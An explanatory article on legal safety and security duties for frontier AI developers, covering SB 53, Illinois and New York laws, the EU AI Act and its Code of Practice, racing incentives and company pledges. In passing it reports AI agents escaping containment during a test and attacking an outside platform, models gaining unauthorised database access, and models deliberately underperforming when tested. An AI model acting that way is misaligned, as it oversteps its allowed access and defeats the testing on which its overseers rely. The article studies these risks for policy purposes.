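# Safety and security obligations on AI companies: what they require and whether they make companies put safety before short-term gain

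## What are safety and security obligations on AI companies?

Safety and security obligations on AI companies are legal duties to find out what serious harm their most capable models could do, reduce that harm, and guard the models against theft and escape. These duties apply to a small number of developers, and nearly all date from 2025 or later. Before then, any company that did this work did so under its own voluntary commitments.

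The central duty in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful class of model and, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. In its safety framework, the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level it considers too risky, and what it does when a model reaches that level. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*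 (2026).

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Other laws cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data, and they mostly govern how people use a system rather than how a company builds one.

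### Safety and security

Safety obligations cover harm that a model causes itself or enables a person to cause. Security obligations cover theft of the model by an intruder, leaks by an employee, and the model's escape from containment, the technical limits that keep a model under test or in internal use from reaching outside systems. A thief would target the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so a theft can undo much of the developer's safety work.

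A model escaping its developer's containment is both a security and a safety problem. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In these cases the developer's security failed to contain the model, and the resulting harm to someone else's system made it a safety failure too.

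Lawmakers have mostly addressed safety and security together. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and pledges for frontier models, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. CSIS found security measures in all but one, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic.

### Seven kinds of duty

The individual duties vary a great deal in wording, but they come down to seven kinds. The table gives one example of each.

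| Kind of duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclose | California: a developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. |
| Assess | EU: the provider of a model with systemic risk evaluates the model and the risks it poses. |
| Mitigate | EU: the same provider takes measures to reduce the risks it has found. |
| Secure | California: a large developer protects unreleased model weights in the way its framework describes. |
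| Report | California: a developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. |
| Submit to outside checks | Illinois, from 2028: a large developer hires an independent auditor every year. |
| Stop | California's failed bill SB 1047: a developer keeps the means to shut a model down completely. |

Several of these laws protect whistleblowers, which supports the duties to report and to submit to outside checks.

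Outside audits and shutdown duties have been by far the hardest requirements to get into law. Drafts of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers to bring in outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement from each. Illinois kept it in its law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. SB 1047 included a shutdown duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no such duty in any of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

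SB 1047 would have required a company to be able to switch off its own model. In November 2026 Newsom instead proposed giving the state emergency shutdown authority and making third-party oversight mandatory (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Several bills in Congress would also provide ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to a lawyer's survey (Tam, *United States*).

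### Publishing a plan, following it, meeting a standard

Duties of the same kind can vary widely in how much they demand. Any of the first five kinds can come in three strengths: the law can require a company to publish a plan, to follow the plan it has published, or to meet a standard set by the state.

Requiring a company to publish a safety plan is very different from requiring it to follow the plan. Suppose a company writes in its plan that it will release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology only after outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to bypass the safeguards. A rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model after three days of testing. The early release violates a law that requires the company to follow its plan, but not one that only requires it to publish the plan, provided the company doesn't lie about the testing.

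The company could remove the two-week promise from its framework before the release. The text of SB 53 allows this but requires the company to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The three-day test would then break no promise, though it would still violate a two-week minimum if the state had set one.

SB 53 uses the first two strengths of obligation. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic information: a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks. The state sets almost no requirements for how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *SB 53*, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes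 no particular standards for the disclosures. The state does set some procedural rules, such as a 15-day deadline for incident reports, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 would have done that, though loosely, by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom's proposal of November 2026 would also impose obligations of the third strength, because it includes baseline safety standards. The EU's AI Act is harder to classify. Its duties to assess and reduce risk apply whatever a company has written in its own framework, so they do more than hold the company to its word. But CSIS describes them as broadly worded and lacking specific measures, and the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice.

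Legislatures hold companies to their own plans partly because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for this reason. Ziosi adds that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that governments may entrench a bad rule if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. On this view, disclosure provides the evidence for better rules later. The California legislature also had the more modest reason that, although it found the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

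As the invented case shows, a company can easily meet a duty of the second strength by promising little. The protection such a duty gives depends on what the company chose to commit to in writing and on whether outsiders can tell if it has kept those commitments.

### Which companies the duties bind

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and presumes that any general-purpose model above it has systemic risk. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any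 developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

Legislators chose a count of operations as a rough proxy for danger because progress in AI has come mostly from scaling up, so the most capable models of any period have generally been the ones that took the most computing to train. The measure is also practical. SB 53 lists what a good definition should offer, which is that a company can determine before training whether the law will cover it, the test is simple, and outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power meets all three criteria fairly well, but a test of dangerous capabilities does badly on the first because it can't be run until the model exists. The revenue threshold limits the costly duties to companies that can pay for them. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million while trying to soften opposition to the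 bill.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the US threshold and around fifteen between the EU's threshold and the US one. These are outside estimates, and the true number may well be higher.

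A training-compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained with less computing. Training methods keep improving, so the same capability takes less computing each year. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and picks up much of its behaviour with a fraction of the computing. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Newsom gave this weakness as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

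The usual example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can have weak safeguards, but weaker evidence that such a model could help to kill 50 people, the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

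SB 53 also has two smaller gaps. The framework duty covers only frontier models, and the law encourages but does not require large developers to report incidents involving their other models. The revenue test also doesn't count investment, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales can train a frontier model without having to publish a framework.

A compute threshold can also catch harmless models. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of these will be ordinary by then, and she calls the resulting paperwork a compliance tax. In the American states, the revenue threshold weakens this objection for small companies but not for large ones. A small company with a harmless model above the compute threshold has to file a short report and do little else.

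Both problems grow with time, so the power to revise the threshold matters more than where it is set today. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal institute's comments on the study that preceded SB 53, warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to go out of date. The EU can correct errors in both directions. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, the European AI Office can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

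### From pledges to law

The first commitments were voluntary, and the law that followed took over much of their content.

- July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, pledge to the White House that they will test models before release and protect unreleased weights.
- May 2024: leading AI companies, 20 by CSIS's count, sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to publish safety frameworks.
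- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- August 2025: the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in December.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: New York amends the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts its law.
- August 2026: the European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
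- January 2027: the New York and Illinois laws take effect, though in Illinois the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo an annual audit start only in January 2028.

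## Why might a company cut corners on safety if no law stops it?

A company can save money and time by skipping safety testing. The risk to the company depends on whom a bad release would hurt, whether anyone can tell that it tested too little, and what its rivals are doing in the meantime. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined the forces that push companies in most industries towards safe products and concluded that these forces seem weaker in AI.

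### Who bears the harm and who can see it coming

Most of the harm that SB 53 targets would fall on outsiders. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, few of the people left without electricity will be the developer's customers, and the developer won't pay for their losses unless a court or regulator makes it. Economists call this a negative externality. Askell and colleagues compare it to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. A company that cares only about profit will spend on prevention only while doing so saves it money, which is too little from everyone else's point of view.

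Very large harms make this worse, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion loses the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest share listing on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but that wouldn't cover such a loss.

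Customers would reward careful safety testing if they could recognise it. A business choosing between two models can compare their prices, speed and answers in an afternoon, but it can't tell whether a developer spent two weeks or three days checking if its model would help someone make biological weapons. Investors are mostly in the same position. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to that of airline passengers, who can't inspect a plane's software. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible harms.

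A developer may not know how safe its model is. Engineers still struggle to explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, and they can't test every possible input. A company can therefore spend too little on testing because it honestly believes its model is harmless.

### The value of shipping first

A company that releases first can win customers who later find switching inconvenient, and it can attract scarce researchers and chips before its rivals do. How long it can test without losing these advantages depends on its lead. Amodei says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, ABC News reported, so two extra months of testing could use up most of a company's lead.

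Being first isn't always worth much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to hurry, and the rest of the argument is weaker. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, where going first brings at least a moderate advantage, rather than as a forecast.

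### Two firms, one test

In a hypothetical example, two firms are about to release similar models, and each can test its model fully or skip the testing. The payoffs below are invented profits in arbitrary units.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | Firm 6, rival 6 | Firm 2, rival 8 |
| **Firm skips** | Firm 8, rival 2 | Firm 4, rival 4 |

If the rival tests, the firm makes 6 by testing its model and 8 by skipping the test. If the rival skips, the firm makes 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. Whatever the rival does, the firm makes 2 more by skipping. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and make 4 each, although they would have made 6 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't count the effect on the public, which ends up with two untested models.

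Askell and colleagues set out the general version. A firm doesn't know what its rival will do, so it assigns a probability, *p*, to the rival testing. It then compares the expected payoffs of its two options:

- Testing: 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + 4*p*.
- Skipping: 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which comes to 4 + 4*p*.

Skipping tests beats testing by 2 at every value of *p*. With these payoffs, even complete trust in the rival wouldn't persuade the firm to test, so the payoffs themselves have to change. Askell and colleagues list four changes that help: a bigger reward when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is careless alone, and a worse result when both are careless. Their fifth factor is trust, which starts to matter once the payoffs have changed enough.

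For example, suppose customers find out when only one firm skips testing, and enough of them leave to cut that firm's payoff from 8 to 5. If its rival tests, a firm now does better by testing too, since it gets 6 instead of 5. If its rival skips, it still does better by skipping. Testing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. Both firms testing is now a stable outcome, but so is both skipping, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

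A newer model of a two-player race covers both situations and adds others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which appears in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model varies the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Under some conditions both players race regardless. Under others both would rather pause but fear that the other won't, much like the firms in the altered example. In other cases both pause, or the leader pauses while the one behind races to catch up. An AI race is therefore not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma.

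Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their version is simplified. They assume companies care only about profit, not because they believe it but because they want to examine something close to a worst case. They also assume that each company deliberately chooses to be either careful or careless and can see clearly what its rival has chosen. In practice, companies can be careful to different degrees, and a company may not know whether a competitor is keeping its word.

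Assuming a single round of competition also makes the outlook too pessimistic. Firms that compete repeatedly can punish a rival's carelessness in the next round, which gives each firm a reason to behave well now. But Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could remove much of this benefit, because a firm that gets far enough ahead may never face another round.

### How much safety a race removes

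The two-firm example shows why companies might skip a test but not how far they would go. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

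A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, disaster is slightly more likely. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if this is above 1.

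The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas when µ is 1, meaning that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

| Race | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

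In this model, adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them makes it safer. The race also becomes safer when skill matters more (a higher µ). If µ rises from 1 to 2 in a race between two teams with full enmity and no information, recklessness improves a team's chances so little that both choose total safety. However, when teams know only their own skill and skill counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

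Surprisingly, the danger increases when all the teams know each other's skill. The best team then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of the possible precautions, and a team that knows it is barely ahead takes almost none.

Laws that require companies to disclose information could make a race more dangerous if competitors learn how close behind they are. But Askell and colleagues expect openness about a company's conduct to build the trust that companies need to cooperate. The transparency reports that California requires contain some of both kinds of information. They probably add little danger, since companies already advertise what their models can do in order to sell them.

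The percentages are not estimates for real companies. The model has a single finish line, a single winner, and no customers, courts or regulators, whereas frontier developers release one AI model after another and may never reach a finish. I think the model's most useful feature is that the teams cut precautions even though they fully count the disaster as their own loss. A race can therefore undermine safety even when the harm doesn't fall on outsiders.

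### What companies have done with their promises

The White House pledges of 2023 provide the fullest record of how companies treat promises that nobody can enforce. Seven companies made eight commitments in July, and eight more companies joined in September. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's most advanced models at the time, so a company could release a weaker model untested without breaking its pledge.

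In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was only a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and most scored zero.

A company that scored zero on this scale may still have strong security for its weights and sensibly keep quiet about it, because disclosing the details could help thieves. The scores are better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell which companies had kept their promises, and a company gains little in reputation from precautions that nobody can see.

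Some companies make their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do so only after judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change publicly.

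In the two-firm example, this clause lets OpenAI avoid the payoff of 2 that a firm gets when it is the only one testing. It could also discourage a rival from skipping tests, since the rival can no longer count on a payoff of 8 if OpenAI will respond by skipping them too. But one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their safeguards, including some that would have been willing to keep them.

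In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It has since repeated this point, and Lawfare quotes it as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a broader chance to deliberate.

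That argument may well be right, and the race models also predict that a company would reach it. The new condition closely resembles the rule in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A pledge with this condition protects least when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Some former employees of these companies have described the same pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". California has since alleged that OpenAI put growth first. Departing employees know things that outsiders don't, but their views may not be typical, since they disagreed strongly enough to leave.

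### What rewards safety without a law

Companies did a good deal of safety work before any law required it, so competition can't be the only influence on their decisions. A developer with a reputation for unsafe products may lose customers, attract lawsuits and bring stricter regulation on itself. Business customers have particular reason to care, because a model that leaks data or behaves erratically damages their own business. The people who build these systems also often care what happens to them, apart from any effect on profit.

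Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition for staff can spread good practice. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

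This mechanism is believable, though the account comes from a chief executive with an interest in telling it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how important the practice is. Amodei says that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

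Investors don't always punish caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. This is thin evidence, because it covers one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks, and the rise may have had other causes.

All these rewards work best for harms that customers notice and can trace to a developer, and much less well for a rare catastrophe that hurts strangers. Liability is meant to cover such catastrophes, but a court can only make a company pay what it has, and only after someone shows it was at fault. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues for keeping liability in full but rejects the view that it is enough to ensure safety.

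The rewards for openness may also fade. In a June 2025 newspaper article, Amodei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published how they tested their models, but that a law might be needed to keep them doing so because their incentive to be open could change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

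### When company heads asked for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt.

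His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

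Evaluators are needed first because no company will slow down for long if it can't check its rival's promises. They let each company see clearly what the other is doing, which Askell and colleagues had to assume.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right."

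The request makes sense if these companies see themselves as stuck in the bottom-right corner of the two-firm table. A firm that expected to gain by being careless alone would be unlikely to ask for a rule that binds everyone, but a firm making 4 when it could make 6 would want one. Amodei's argument fits this reading, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

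A leading company might also call for a slowdown to protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom but notes that when Anthropic proposed a slowdown, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newer companies that can't afford it. The revenue thresholds in the state laws partly address that objection, but they don't cover an agreement among the leaders to limit progress, which could preserve today's ranking.

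A company's motives show more clearly in what it gives up voluntarily than in what it asks of others. Anthropic's evaluators and six-week delay both required it to give something up, so it backed its call with action. But six weeks is well within the few months that Amodei says usually separate US rivals, and a company in front can lose part of its lead without falling behind. We can't tell from the delay what Anthropic would do if it were in second place.

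Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. It exists because rivals who cooperate usually do so at their customers' expense, for instance by fixing prices. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing that would clearly benefit the public.

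A law avoids this problem and also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement, which is why Amodei called regulating all US frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace. A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models he says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

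## What do the EU, China and South Korea require?

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). China checks public AI services before they launch, mostly for forbidden content. South Korea imposes a lighter version of the EU's duties.

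### What the AI Act asks for

The Act's duties grow with the size of the model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of such a model to document it, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

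Above 10^25 operations the Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider takes on four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
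- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

The Act defines systemic risk much more loosely than California defines catastrophic risk, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

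Article 55 doesn't specify how long a company must test, whom it must hire as testers or which results are too dangerous. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of this detail. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

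### Notifying the Commission

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, forty times the EU threshold. The table shows the developer's main deadlines.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 operations | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Approves its safety framework |
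| Within five business days of approving it | Gives the AI Office the full framework |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment and judges the risks acceptable |
| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office a report on the model |
| At least every six months after release | Updates the report, if the model is still among its most capable |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews the framework and whether it has followed it |

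The first deadline usually falls before the model exists. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. The developer must report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep checking, because further training could push the model over it.

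A company bears the burden of proof in rebutting the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and might offer forecasts of the model's test scores as evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it about the model. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

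The duty to assess and reduce risk starts with the main training run and continues for as long as the model is in use. The Commission counts later versions that the company develops from that run as the same model. The duties apply less clearly to a model that a company builds only for internal deployment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but the Code covers a signatory's own use of its models as well as its customers' use.

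### Writing the framework

Besides its risk levels and their safeguards, the company sets out in its framework when it will run quick tests during development. It also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company goes ahead with a model, it has to describe how.

The Code makes it harder for a company to comply while promising little, because it requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. But a handful of developers largely determine what best practice is, and the definition is vague enough to leave plenty of room for dispute.

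A company can satisfy the Code's rules on internal decision-making by putting risk monitoring under a senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or products, and having a board committee oversee the whole process. The company must give these people enough money, staff and computing power. This gives someone at the company a reason to argue for delaying a release when a rival is about to launch, although the chief executive can still overrule them.

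### Finding and measuring the risks

Every signatory has to examine four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **Weapons:** the model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.
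- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers much of the first three but doesn't include manipulation. The Code also asks companies to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health, democratic processes and animal welfare, and concentration of power. Each company decides which of these are serious enough to count.

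The company then develops scenarios for each risk, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so the Code requires testers to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model would. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly when it detects a test. They need suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal only shows that a safeguard worked once.

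The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, though this is an example and not a strict minimum. A company would still find it hard to defend cutting its testing to three days to beat a rival.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. One of the two exceptions is for a company that searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A public call open for 20 business days could be enough of a search.

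A company can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is about as safe as an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenarios, and have no known differences that would make it materially riskier. This saves companies from repeating work on minor models. But any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some new models could therefore get lighter treatment because they are compared with a model that was not tested very well.

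The resulting estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate" or "critical". Requiring numbers would probably produce false precision, since nobody has good data on how often AI models help to cause disasters. But with labels, two companies could in good faith rate the same test results differently, which makes it hard for the AI Office to hold them to the same standard.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

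Suppose the example company finds that its model, without safeguards, gives beginners far more help with growing a dangerous virus than it had expected. The company compares this result with the risk levels in its framework. For each of the four required risks, the levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve after testing, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

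The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Here they aren't, so it has to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment. If the same problem emerged after release, the company might have to withdraw the model.

In the EU, the company, not the regulator, sets the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and it must justify that level to the AI Office. The EU's rules therefore fall between a law that makes companies follow their own plans and one that sets a standard for them. The Commission could find that a company with a very lax level had failed to reduce systemic risk as the Act requires, even if the company had followed its plan.

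Under the Code, a company must judge the risk of its own model acceptable before going ahead, even if a rival has been careless. This would still apply to OpenAI, which signed the Code, if it used its own framework's clause about rivals' releases. But signatories may consider what other models on the market can do, so OpenAI could argue that one more model with similar abilities adds little danger. I expect arguments about rivals to reappear in this form.

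### Adding safeguards

The Code lets companies choose their safeguards. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it to vetted users before everyone else. The safeguards they choose must withstand attempts to break them, such as retraining the model to stop refusing. If the decision to release depends heavily on a safeguard, the company must test it more thoroughly. Signatories must also secure unreleased weights against outside thieves, insiders and the model itself.

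The example company might filter questions about viruses and offer full access only to approved laboratories. A company that plans to publish its model's weights has fewer options, because it can't rely on filters once people download the weights. Whether safeguards are adequate under the Code therefore depends partly on how the company intends to release the model.

### Reporting to the AI Office

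The company has to explain its decision in a Model Report, stating in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each evaluation, so that the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the company's summary. It also contains any available reports from outside evaluators and a rough plan for developing the model over the next six months.

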